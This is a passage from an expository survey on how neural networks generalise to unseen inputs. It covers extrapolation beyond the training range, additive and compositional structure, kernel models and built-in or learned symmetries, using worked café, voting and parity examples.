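On all nine combinations, the degree-4 polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs. The output is −1 if either input is −1, otherwise 0 if either is 0, and otherwise 1. This rule is simple, and its degree is high only because we wrote it as a polynomial. The Transformer learns a separate vector for each of the three symbols instead of receiving them as numbers, so the rules it tends to learn need not be those of low degree in x₁ and x₂. It may tend to learn rules that only check whether a symbol is present. That would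 fit its success at detecting symbols in long inputs, but one target is weak evidence for it.

The two-valued version is weak evidence in the same direction. For bits, the smaller of x₁ and x₂ is (x₁ + x₂ − 1 + x₁x₂)/2, which is the leaky interpolator with a leakage of one half. The plain Transformer Ma and colleagues trained leaked about 40%, close to this, but the one Abbe and colleagues trained leaked much less.

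Training details may explain some of the difference. Abbe and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and stopped once the loss was low enough. When Pushkin and colleagues tried that rate on the three-valued product, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though the coefficient of x₁x₂ seemed likely to end up largest. They suggest that slower training or earlier stopping may strengthen the preference for low degree, but they did not test this.

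Transformers sometimes do learn the min-degree interpolator when inputs take more than two values. With five values per input, the target f(x) = 1 and x₁ always 1 in training, the Transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁. A random features model with the activation (1 + z)² learned a linear function on the same task. On the product x₁x₂, random features models came close to the min-degree interpolator and the Transformer did not. With normally distributed inputs and four common activations, the random features models learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1, with a weight of at most about 0.04 on x₁x₂. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that a preference for low degree does not describe either kind of model in general, and they offer no alternative description.

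### Real inputs beyond the training range

If an input can be any real number, an unseen value may be larger than any in training. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how MLPs with ReLU activations behave on such values. Each ReLU unit changes slope only at its threshold. Far enough along any straight line from the origin, no unit crosses its threshold again, so the network's output is linear from that point on.

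This alone does not establish how far an input must be for the output to be nearly linear. Xu and colleagues prove that for a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t measures the distance travelled. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs became almost linear as soon as the inputs left the training range, so the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they correctly extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, because that sum is linear in every direction from the origin.

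Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compare activations in *Exactness at Inference* by fitting x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the tangent at the edge, 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A sigmoid network levels off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single unit of GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in Transformers, grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network usually contains units facing both ways, so it grows on both sides. Their GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

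Even a linear target, the favourable case, needs the right training data. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Networks extrapolated badly when one input was constant in training, which is the same gap as x₁ = 1 above, and when some inputs were always positive. Ordinary linear regression can handle inputs that are always positive, because the line on the positive side determines the line on the negative side. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side, so it needs examples from both.

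Rocha and colleagues state two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must distinguish the target from every other function the network can represent. For example, a ReLU network recovers |x| with almost no error if the training interval contains the corner at zero. The network fails on a sawtooth with fifty teeth if training covers only three of them.

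The second condition, however, overstates what the data can determine. A ReLU network could fit |x| perfectly on the training interval and have another corner at x = 10, and no training example would rule this out. Training must also have an implicit bias towards functions without extra corners outside the interval. Xu and colleagues therefore rightly base their analysis on gradient descent as well as on what the network can represent.

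Adding *layer normalisation* to a network can replace the linear growth with a plateau. It rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, to have mean 0 and variance 1, which largely removes the effect of multiplying a large input by ten. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on training, because the paper also shows that a normalised network can have other weights that fit the data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

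Ziomek and colleagues tested layer normalisation on proteins by training networks on those with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicting a structural measure for larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, and those without it explained 31%. Both explained about 60% on smaller proteins. But on a linear toy target, the normalised networks' predictions levelled off while the correct answer kept growing, and Ziomek and colleagues accept that a bounded prediction can be wrong. Predictions from networks with many inputs may level off even without layer normalisation. Rocha and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Kang and colleagues that these networks' predictions tend to drift towards the best constant guess as inputs become less familiar.

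Xu and colleagues propose giving the network the non-linear part of the task, so that it only has to learn a nearly linear part. They tested this on predicting the motion of objects under gravity. Networks given masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then added a feature for each pair of objects, which they had to know the law of gravity to choose: the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. This added no new information, but it left the network with a calculation close to a weighted sum, and the error on unseen masses and distances fell substantially.

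## New pairings of familiar values

An input can be new even though every value in it is familiar. Suppose a café sells sandwiches with three breads and three fillings, and a learner sees the prices of some of them. The training data includes every bread and every filling, but not every pairing. Without an assumption about how prices are set, an unseen sandwich could have any price. But if each price is the price of the bread plus the price of the filling, the prices of a few sandwiches can determine the rest.

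### Filling in a table of sums

A function of two attributes is *additive* if f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), where g depends only on the first attribute and h only on the second. Let a and b be two values of the first attribute, and c and d two values of the second. Then

f(b, c) + f(a, d) − f(a, c) = g(b) + h(c) + g(a) + h(d) − g(a) − h(c) = g(b) + h(d),

which is f(b, d). Three pairs therefore determine the fourth. In the table below, the learner has seen the five prices in ordinary type, and the four in italics follow from them.

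| | Cheese | Egg | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 5 | *6* |
| Rye | *4* | 6 | 7 |
| Bagel | *6* | *8* | 9 |

Rye with cheese, for example, costs 6 + 3 − 5 = 4. Working out the price of the bagel with cheese takes two steps. The bagel with egg costs 6 + 9 − 7 = 8, so the bagel with cheese costs 8 + 3 − 5 = 6.

Five prices in other places may determine nothing more.

| | Cheese | Egg | Ham |
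|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Rye | 4 | 6 | ? |
| Bagel | ? | ? | 9 |

If white bread costs 1, the bagel could cost 4 and the ham 5, or the bagel could cost 1 and the ham 8. White bread with ham would cost 6 in the first case and 9 in the second. All four missing prices are undetermined in the same way.

### The connectivity condition

To see which placements work, draw a point for each bread and each filling, and a line between each bread and filling the learner has seen together. For an additive target, the seen pairs determine all the missing ones if and only if this graph is connected, meaning you can get from any point to any other along the lines.

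If the graph is connected and the pair (b, d) is missing, some path leads from b to d, alternating between the two attributes. We can find the missing output by alternately adding and subtracting the outputs of the pairs along this path, starting with addition. Each value between the two ends belongs to two neighbouring pairs, so its contribution is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. The path has an odd number of lines, so the last output is added and the total is g(b) + h(d). The three-term formula corresponds to the path from b to c to a to d.

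If the graph has separate pieces, we can add any number t to g for every first-attribute value in one piece and subtract t from h for every second-attribute value in the same piece. This changes no seen output, because each seen pair has both values in the piece or neither. The output of a pair with only one value in the piece changes by t or −t, so it could be any number. Every value occurs in training, so each piece contains values of both attributes and such pairs exist.

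If one attribute has n values and the other has m, n + m − 1 pairs can be enough to connect the graph. For two attributes with 100 values each, that is 199 of the 10,000 pairs.

But with so few pairs, the data cannot show whether the target is additive. The five prices in the first table form no loop in the graph, so any five numbers in those places would fit some additive rule. The second table contains a loop, which allows a check. If the target is additive, white with cheese plus rye with egg should cost the same as white with egg plus rye with cheese, and both totals are 9.

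In two-bit parity without (−1, −1), the assumption is false, but the training data can't reveal this because the three seen pairs connect all four values without a loop. The data and the assumption fully determine the prediction for the missing pair, which the formula gives as −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The min-degree interpolator gives the same wrong answer, while the true value is 1.

### When the fit is not exact

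Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a version of the connectivity condition that allows for errors in training. They take two additive functions and divide their average squared difference on the test distribution by the same average on the training distribution. The largest possible ratio, τ, limits how much a training error can grow. They show that

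τ ≤ (2/λ₂) · max Q(v)/P(v),

where P(v) and Q(v) are the frequencies of a single attribute value v in training and testing. The number λ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often each pair occurs in training. It is zero if the graph is disconnected and close to zero if only rare pairs link two large parts of it.

In the café, suppose the five seen sandwiches are equally common in training and all nine are equally common in testing. For the first table, the bound is about 17. If the learner had seen one full row and one full column, also five sandwiches, the bound would be 10. The difference makes sense because errors add up along a path. In the first table, the price of the bagel with cheese depends on five seen prices, while with a full row and column every missing price depends on three.

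Dong and Ma also treat real-valued attributes. Their example is a model that predicts lightning storms from rainfall and temperature, trained on data from the American west coast and used on the east coast. Each attribute has a similar range on both coasts, but rain comes with low temperatures in the west and much less so in the east. If every pair of attributes has a joint normal distribution and each attribute has the same distribution in training and in use, an additive model's error grows at most by a factor of d/λ, where d is the number of attributes and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. For two attributes with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 20. It becomes infinite when the correlation is perfect, because the learner then cannot separate the two effects.

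These bounds apply only if the learned function is itself additive. Dong and Ma prove that without such a restriction, two-layer networks can agree perfectly in training but still differ greatly on the missing region.

### Parts that combine in other ways

Many targets have separable parts but are not sums of them. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) study images of two small shapes, or sprites, one of which can cover the other. In their model, a separate network draws each sprite from its position, shape, size and colour. A fixed *composition function* then combines the two drawings.

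They prove that such a model is right on every new pairing if it fits the training data exactly and shares the true composition function. Training must also meet two conditions. Every description of each sprite must occur, and each must occur with enough different partners to reveal its whole effect. If the front sprite always hides the same half of the rear one, for example, the model cannot learn what the hidden half looks like. (The theorem also requires the functions to be smooth and the learned parts to match the true ones at one starting point, though the experiments did not enforce the latter.)

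In the main experiment, one sprite stayed in a base configuration while the other varied. The researchers used two base configurations for the front sprite, so that it did not always cover the same area. They used R², the share of variance explained, to compare their model with an ordinary network of about the same size. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average image.

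| Model and training data | R² on the training region | R² on all pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all kinds of pairing | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Ordinary network, one sprite fixed | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Built-in composition, one sprite fixed | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The ordinary network had enough capacity, since it did well when training covered all kinds of pairing, but nothing led it to treat the sprites separately. When Wiedemer and colleagues removed some sprite positions from training altogether, the score of the model with built-in composition fell to 0.895, and its errors were concentrated at those positions. When they kept the sprites so close together that part of the rear one was always hidden, the score fell to 0.589. But the second condition is stricter than necessary, because a version with transparent sprites violated it and still reached 0.979.

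These models receive a full description of each sprite, which helps a lot. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators did worse on new combinations when their training descriptions were coarse or incomplete.

In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) train, without descriptions, an encoder that turns an image into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into the image. The decoder is additive, meaning that each block of the code produces its own image and the output is the sum of these images. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact, then each block corresponds to one object and the decoder can correctly draw new pairings of object states that it has seen separately.

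This guarantee needs more conditions than the café example does. The true images must also be sums, which excludes objects that hide each other. The attributes must vary continuously, different states must give different images, and the images must depend on the attributes in a sufficiently non-linear way. The training region must be in one piece, because otherwise a block of the code could represent one object in one part of the region and the other object in another part.

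Lachapelle and colleagues trained an additive decoder and an ordinary one on images of two balls at various heights, leaving out images with both balls in the upper half. Only the additive decoder could draw the missing images. On those images, the additive model's code scored 89.5 out of 100 for matching the true heights, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model's. The researchers stress that separating the objects in the code is not enough, because an unrestricted decoder can still produce anything from a new combination of code blocks.

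Sometimes random variation in the outputs can replace the assumption of additivity. Suppose a laboratory has tested two drugs separately and wants to predict their combined effect. The tests connect all the doses but form no loop, so the laboratory can't tell from the average effects whether the drugs interact. For doses x and y, the rules eˣ⁺ʸ and eˣ + eʸ − 1 give the same result whenever one dose is zero, but when both doses are 1, the first gives 7.4 and the second 4.4.

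Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use the spread of the outcomes to tell such rules apart. If the noise ε acts inside the exponential, as in eˣ⁺ʸ⁺ᵋ, the outcomes spread out more at higher doses, even with one drug, whereas if the noise is added to the effect, the spread stays the same. They prove that single-drug data determine the outcomes of combinations within a class of models with noise inside the interaction, provided that the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise, among other conditions. They report good predictions on real drug combinations, although their neural-network version does not enforce all the conditions of the theorem. The approach still depends on an assumption, in this case about how noise enters the outcome.

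### What a network does with an unseen pair

An ordinary network can represent many functions that are not additive, so training may not produce the right answer even when additivity would determine it. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out what happens in *kernel models*, such as random features models. A kernel model's output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

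Suppose the similarity K depends only on how many attributes two inputs share, and call it K₀, K₁ or K₂ for none, one or two. No training input shares both attributes with an unseen pair (b, d), so K₂ never enters the calculation. The output is

f(b, d) = K₀W + (K₁ − K₀)(W_b + W_d),

where W is the sum of all the weights wᵢ, W_b the sum over training inputs that contain b, and W_d the sum over those that contain d. This is a constant plus a value for b plus a value for d. The model is therefore additive on unseen pairs whatever the target is. For inputs with more attributes, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output on an unseen input is a sum of values for the single attributes and for the smaller combinations that did occur in training.

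Some tasks are out of reach for such a model. If A and B belong to the same group, and so do B and C, then A and C must belong to the same group too. The model cannot draw this conclusion in general, because "same group" is not an additive function of the two items. (Two-bit parity is the smallest case, since the product of two bits is +1 exactly when they are equal.)

A model can get even an additive target wrong on unseen pairs. K₂ lets the model store a separate correction for each pair seen in training. Training reaches the fit with the smallest weights, which relies partly on the single attributes and partly on these corrections. An unseen pair has no stored correction, so the answer is distorted. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. Leakage in random features models has the same cause, but with an additive target it moves the answer away from the truth.

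They calculate the size of the effect for a task in which each item has a hidden value and the target is the sum of two values. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of p chosen items. If the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the chosen items, the model's answer on an unseen pair is the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S measures how much of the model's representation encodes each attribute on its own. If nothing encodes exact pairs, S is 1/2 and m is 1. If S = 0.4 and p = 1, the model's answers are two-thirds of what they should be, even though the training pairs connect every item. With five chosen items, the answers reach 91% of what they should be. In very deep random ReLU networks, exact pairs take up almost the entire representation, so the model works like a look-up table and learns almost nothing about new pairs.

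Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks on pairs of pictures placed side by side, with a hidden value for each category of picture. They used convolutional networks for handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers for photographs. An additive rule predicted the networks' answers on unseen pairs well, but the answers were too small by a roughly constant factor, as in the kernel model. The answers improved when training included more rows and columns of the table. They also improved when the two pictures were further apart, which makes it harder for a convolutional network to encode them as one unit. The theory is therefore a good qualitative guide to these networks, but it gives no bounds on their errors.

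Inputs in their other main task have three attributes, a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second does in context 2. Half of each feature's values indicate category 1 and the other half indicate category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out all inputs whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Answering "category 1" in context 1 and "category 2" in context 2 is then right for two-thirds of the remaining data but wrong for all the missing inputs.

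Kernel models can in principle learn a correct rule for this task, because training includes every pairing of a context with a feature value. Whether they did depended on their depth and activation function. Some scored 100% on the missing inputs, while others scored 0% because they used the context as a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. The image networks also did worse than chance on this version, but they did better than chance when training left out fewer combinations, which makes the context less informative.

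### How many pairs a network needs

An additive learner needs at least a connected graph, but networks trained from scratch seem to need more. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two attributes of an image, such as its colour and shape. With three values of each attribute and six of the nine pairs in training, accuracy was near 100% on seen pairs but often much lower on unseen ones. In one data set, accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%.

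With up to four times as many images of the same pairs, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen pairs. This is less surprising given that each colour in that experiment occurred with only one shape. The graph was therefore in three pieces, and a network could name the shape in every training image from its colour, however many images of the same pairs were added.

Training on more pairs improved accuracy on the rest. When training covered between 25% and 75% of the pairs, accuracy was around 60–80%. Above 75% coverage, it exceeded 90% on most of the data sets, and the networks' internal representations also became nearly additive, so that the vector for a red square was close to a vector for red plus a vector for square.

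Uselis and colleagues prove that two partners for each value are enough to generalise to unseen pairs if the representations are exactly additive and have enough independent directions to tell the values apart. The arrangement of the training pairs also matters. Four colours and four shapes can form two separate 2-by-2 blocks, in which every value has two partners but the vectors for pairs across the blocks remain undetermined. A single ring of pairs linking all eight values avoids this problem.

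Pretraining provides part of the additive structure. The researchers tested large image models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which had been pretrained on huge image collections, with two partners for each value. In every data set, the best model identified at least one of the attributes with over 90% accuracy on unseen pairs, but no model was perfect on every data set. Some of the "unseen" pairs may also have appeared in the pretraining collections.

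*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, also become less accurate on unseen combinations as more combinations are left out of training. The drop is especially large for spatial relations, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images helped little. The paper takes this as a sign of a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models.

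That conclusion seems too strong for simpler attributes. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), accuracy on unseen colour-shape pairs rose from 38.4% when training covered a quarter of the pairs to 100% when it covered three-quarters. The numbers of colours and shapes were fixed, and every setting had about 15,000 training images. The number of pairs held out mattered more than which pairs they were. With four shapes, eight colours and half of the pairs in training, four of five random selections gave 100% accuracy and the other gave 87.5%.

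Across twelve settings with four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours, accuracy levelled off once each shape had appeared with about six colours on average. If that number also holds for larger sets of colours, the required share of pairs will shrink as the set grows, from 75% with eight colours to 6% with a hundred.

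## Targets with a known symmetry

A known symmetry can determine a missing output from a single seen one, whereas additivity can determine a missing price from several seen prices. For example, if swapping two voters' votes never changes the result, anyone who has seen the result with the votes one way round also knows it the other way round.

### One seen input settles its class

A function f is *invariant* under a change g of the input if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. A group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone without leaving the set, such as all the ways of reordering the bits. Two inputs belong to the same class if a change in the group turns one into the other. A function that is invariant under every change in the group has the same output on every member of a class.

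Suppose the target f and the learned function h are both invariant, and h is right on one seen input x. Every other member of the class is gx for some change g, so

h(gx) = h(x) = f(x) = f(gx).

So h is right on the whole class, including any members missing from the training set. The argument doesn't apply to a class that has no members there.

A function f is *equivariant* if applying a transformation g to the input changes the output in a known way, f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is the matching change to the output. If the learned function h is equivariant in the same way and correct on x, it is also correct on gx, because h(gx) = g′h(x) = g′f(x) = f(gx).

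These classes can be very large. Reordering the bits divides the 32,768 possible 15-bit inputs into 16 classes, one for each possible number of −1s. But reordering never changes the number of −1s, so it doesn't help when training limits that number, as in one version of the longer-parity problem, and leaves the excluded classes with no training examples.

### The two missing votes

In the voting example, the training data omits (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). Exchanging voters 2 and 3 turns (−1, −1, +1) into (−1, +1, −1), which is in the training data with the result −1. A function that is invariant under this exchange and fits the training data must therefore output −1 on (−1, −1, +1), whereas the min-degree interpolator outputs +1. Invariance under exchanging voters 1 and 2 would not determine the output, because that exchange leaves (−1, −1, +1) unchanged.

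Exchanging voters leaves (−1, −1, −1) unchanged, so this input is alone in its class. Determining its value requires another fact about majority, that flipping all the votes flips the result. Abbe and colleagues give this as their example of equivariance. Since (+1, +1, +1) gives +1, (−1, −1, −1) must give −1. Flipping alone would have been enough for this particular gap, because (−1, −1, +1) is the flip of (+1, +1, −1), which is also in training.

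A learner that has only the exchange symmetry still needs another preference to determine its output on (−1, −1, −1). If it outputs t there, its weight on x₁x₂x₃ is −(t + 5)/8, so a preference for low degree leads to t = −5, with a squared error of 16. The symmetry makes the learner exactly right on the other missing input, so its average squared error over the two is 8, twice that of the plain min-degree interpolator, although it gets both signs right.

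### Architecture, extra data or a penalty

A network's architecture can impose a symmetry. A network that applies the same function to every bit and then adds up the results cannot depend on the order of the bits. The equivalence-class argument then applies in full, provided the network fits the training data.

The symmetry has to be imposed during training. Suppose we train an ordinary network, it learns the min-degree interpolator for majority, and we then average its outputs over all orders of the votes. On the three inputs with two −1s, its outputs are +1, −1 and −1, so the average is −1/3 on all three. This is closer to the correct value of −1 on the missing input, but it makes the two seen inputs wrong. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) shows that averaging after training can increase error without limit when the data distribution lacks the symmetry, at least for models with fewer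 parameters than training examples. A region missing from training often breaks the symmetry of the distribution.

*Data augmentation* adds transformed copies of the training examples with the appropriate labels. For majority, reordering the votes in seen examples produces (−1, −1, +1) with the label −1, so this input is no longer missing from the training set.

Training can penalise a learner when transforming the input changes its output. This penalty can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so training can include inputs from the missing region. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that Transformers and graph networks trained with such a penalty matched or outperformed networks with the symmetry built in.

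*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) points out that neither of these softer methods guarantees a symmetric network. They may work better together. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) finds that, under some geometric conditions on the architecture, gradient descent on augmented data keeps a symmetric network symmetric, and that adding a regulariser also draws other networks towards symmetry.

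Building the symmetry into the model seems to use computation more efficiently. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared Transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a rigid-body collision problem. With enough passes through augmented data, the ordinary models needed no more training examples than the symmetric ones, but the symmetric models performed better at every compute budget tested.

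### The sum of cyclic triples

Abbe and colleagues tried a penalty on a target with 15 bits, numbered from 0 to 14 and arranged in a circle:

f(x) = x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁.

Training leaves out every input with (x₀, x₁, x₂) = (−1, −1, −1), which is an eighth of all inputs. On the rest, the first product equals

x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1,

so the min-degree interpolator has this expression in its place. On the missing inputs the expression equals 7, while the product is −1. The interpolator is therefore off by 8 on every missing input, and the squared error is 64. Averaged over all inputs, it is 64/8 = 8.

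An encoder-only Transformer trained without the penalty had an error of 8.14 ± 0.9 over ten runs, which is what the min-degree interpolator predicts if the average is over all inputs. Abbe and colleagues then added the penalty

E[ (h(x) − h(πx))² ],

where h is the network's function, x is a random input and π is a random reordering of the bits. They estimated it at each training step from 256 random inputs and one reordering. The error fell to 0.95 ± 0.13, and the network recovered most of the weight on x₀x₁x₂.

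### Why the wrong symmetry helped

The penalty is zero only for functions that are invariant under all reorderings, and the target is not. Only 30 of the 1.3 trillion reorderings of 15 bits leave it unchanged, namely the rotations of the circle and their reversals. For example, the target is 9 if three adjacent bits are −1, but −3 if the three are far apart. A function that ignores order must give the same answer in both cases.

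The target therefore incurs a penalty itself. The penalty on a function is twice the squared weight lost by averaging it over all reorderings. The target has a squared weight of 15. Averaging spreads its 15 products evenly over all 455 triples, which leaves 15²/455, or about 0.5, so the penalty is about 29. For the min-degree interpolator it is about 38, because that function replaces one asymmetric product with six asymmetric terms and a constant. The penalty thus favours the target, but not because the penalty captures the target's symmetry.

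The interpolator with the lowest penalty isn't the target either. It gives each missing input the average output of the seen inputs with the same number of −1s. Its error over all inputs is about 1.9, no better than answering 0 on the whole unseen domain. The trained network did better, probably because its bias toward low degree preserved the other 14 products and the penalty mainly affected the choice between x₀x₁x₂ and its replacement. If the network can only mix those two, the penalty is lowest with about 85% of the weight on x₀x₁x₂, and the error is then about 0.2.

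The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can counteract the min-degree preference, but it doesn't show that the network learned the cyclic symmetry. The result also depended on the penalty being soft. An architecture that ignored the order of the bits would have an error of at least 14.5, barely below the 15 from always answering 0. Even a soft penalty makes the network fit the training data less closely here, so some of the remaining error of 0.95 may be on seen inputs.

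The correct symmetry, rotation, would determine the output on many more of the missing inputs, 4,095 out of 4,096. Any missing input that contains a +1 can be rotated until a +1 is among the first three bits, and the result is a seen input. The exception is the input with all bits −1, which is alone in its class, as in the voting example. This time a preference for low degree gives the right answer, because changing the output on that input would add a product of all 15 bits.

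### When the assumed symmetry is false

The figure of 14.5 is an instance of a general bound. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the squared error of an invariant function is at least the average variance of the target within each class. The function reaches this minimum by outputting the average for each class. When the outputs are labels, it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common label in each class.

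One test of this used printed digits and a network that is invariant under quarter turns and reflections. Since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, the bound limits the network's accuracy to 90%. It reached 92.5%, probably because the two digits don't match exactly in every font. An ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6%. On the digit 6 alone, accuracy was 63% for the invariant network and 95% for the ordinary one.

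Errors like these show up in the data, but a symmetry can also relate seen inputs only to inputs that never occur. Wang and colleagues call such a symmetry *extrinsic*. It can still make learning harder. In one of their tasks, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so mirror images of the scenes never occurred. A network with mirror symmetry built in could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. An earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), argues that extrinsic symmetry may also help.

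When part of the domain is missing from training, the transformed inputs do occur in use, unlike in those tests, and the training data cannot show whether the symmetry holds for them. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, propose assuming every symmetry on a known list unless the training data contradict it. They argue that people who collect data tend to vary what matters, so if all the photos in a collection are upright, orientation probably has no effect on the labels.

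Assuming a symmetry is reasonable for photos, but the same assumption can be right for one target and wrong for another. Take two bits with (−1, −1) missing from training, and suppose that flipping both bits leaves the output unchanged. The training data for both parity and the maximum fit this assumption, since (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same output under each. The assumption then gives (−1, −1) the same output as (+1, +1), which is +1. That is correct for parity but wrong for the maximum, which is −1 there.

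### Learning a symmetry from examples

A learner might instead learn a symmetry from some classes of object and apply it to others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits rotated to eight angles. In training, nine digits appeared at every angle, while the tenth never appeared upright. An MLP, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer were all much less accurate on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help.

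Accuracy improved with more angles, but Perin and Deny's analysis of kernel models suggests that the improvement came from similarity between images rather than from learning the symmetry. The models succeed when images of different digits are very different and neighbouring angles look alike, so that a missing image closely resembles seen images of the same digit. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that are not built in.

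Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), networks learned invariances from as few as 50 objects and applied them to new classes. When choosing among five alternatives, they were about 90% accurate, or about 70% for changes of viewpoint. Perin and Deny's networks may have done worse because no upright image in their training data was the tenth digit, which was evidence against the correct answer, whereas networks tested on completely new classes have no such evidence.

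Extending a symmetry to larger transformations seems easier than extending it to a class whose training examples lack some of the transformations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-block Transformer to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. They augmented the training data with small shifts, rotations or changes of scale and tested larger ones. The Transformer's invariance extended beyond the training range for all three. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes points separately before combining them, fell almost to chance on larger shifts.

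The Transformer's architecture probably contributes to this, because attention scores are learned products of pairs of points. In the simplest case they are ordinary inner products, which rotation does not change. Transformations that distort angles were much harder to learn, even with many augmented copies. Augmentation therefore seems to work best when the architecture makes the symmetry easy to express.

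Other methods let the learner find symmetries. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) train a network on examples of transformed images to represent the transformations as operations on its internal code. The network could classify digits under rotations and shifts outside the training range, though they expect difficulties with more complex images. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) proves that a statistical test on labelled data can identify which members of a known finite group are symmetries of the target. But such a test can compare only labelled inputs. If (−1, −1) is missing, the test would accept flipping both bits as a symmetry of both parity and the maximum, although only parity has that symmetry.

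## Familiar subproblems in new surroundings

The square of 3 is 9 in any calculation that contains it. This too is an invariance, because changing the rest of the calculation doesn't change the subproblem's answer. A learner that reads only the subproblem has this invariance automatically, but one that reads the whole calculation has to learn it, and may instead learn a rule that depends on the surroundings. *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, compares two such learners on nested calculations modulo 10.

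### Two views of one calculation

One of the expressions is add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)). The sum of squares is 4 + 9 = 13, which is 3 modulo 10, and the double is 8, so the answer is 3 + 8 = 11, which is 1 modulo 10. A program evaluates each expression and writes out every step, marking where it opens a subproblem (a call) and where it passes back the result (a return). To find sum_of_squares(2, 3), it opens add(square(2), square(3)), which opens square(2) and then square(3). At most four problems are open at once. The complete trace has 100 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

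The first learner uses *chain of thought*, writing out intermediate steps in one growing sequence before the answer. It trains on the whole trace and can read every earlier token at each step. The second learner is a *recursive model*. It starts a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the result back to the problem that called it. The text it can read at any moment is the *active frame*. While it works out square(3), the frame doesn't include the 4 that square(2) returned. This learner trains on the same trace split into eleven short examples.

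Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, introduced recursive models because long traces do not fit into a language model's limited context. They prove that every computable problem has a decomposition in which each subproblem needs exponentially less context than a single continuous trace. (*Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same name for software that stores a long prompt outside an existing model and lets the model call itself on parts of it.) The later work sets aside the reduction in context and examines whether isolating subproblems also changes which rule the model learns.

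### The shortest rule that fits

*Minimum-description-length* (MDL) learning picks the rule with the shortest description, in some fixed language, among those that fit the training data. No description may be the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−L), where L is a description's length in bits, add up to at most 1 over all rules. These weights are a prior much like that of Solomonoff induction, but MDL uses one rule instead of mixing them all.

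Suppose the n training examples are independent draws and the target f has a description of |f| bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error rate on fresh draws is at most

(|f| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

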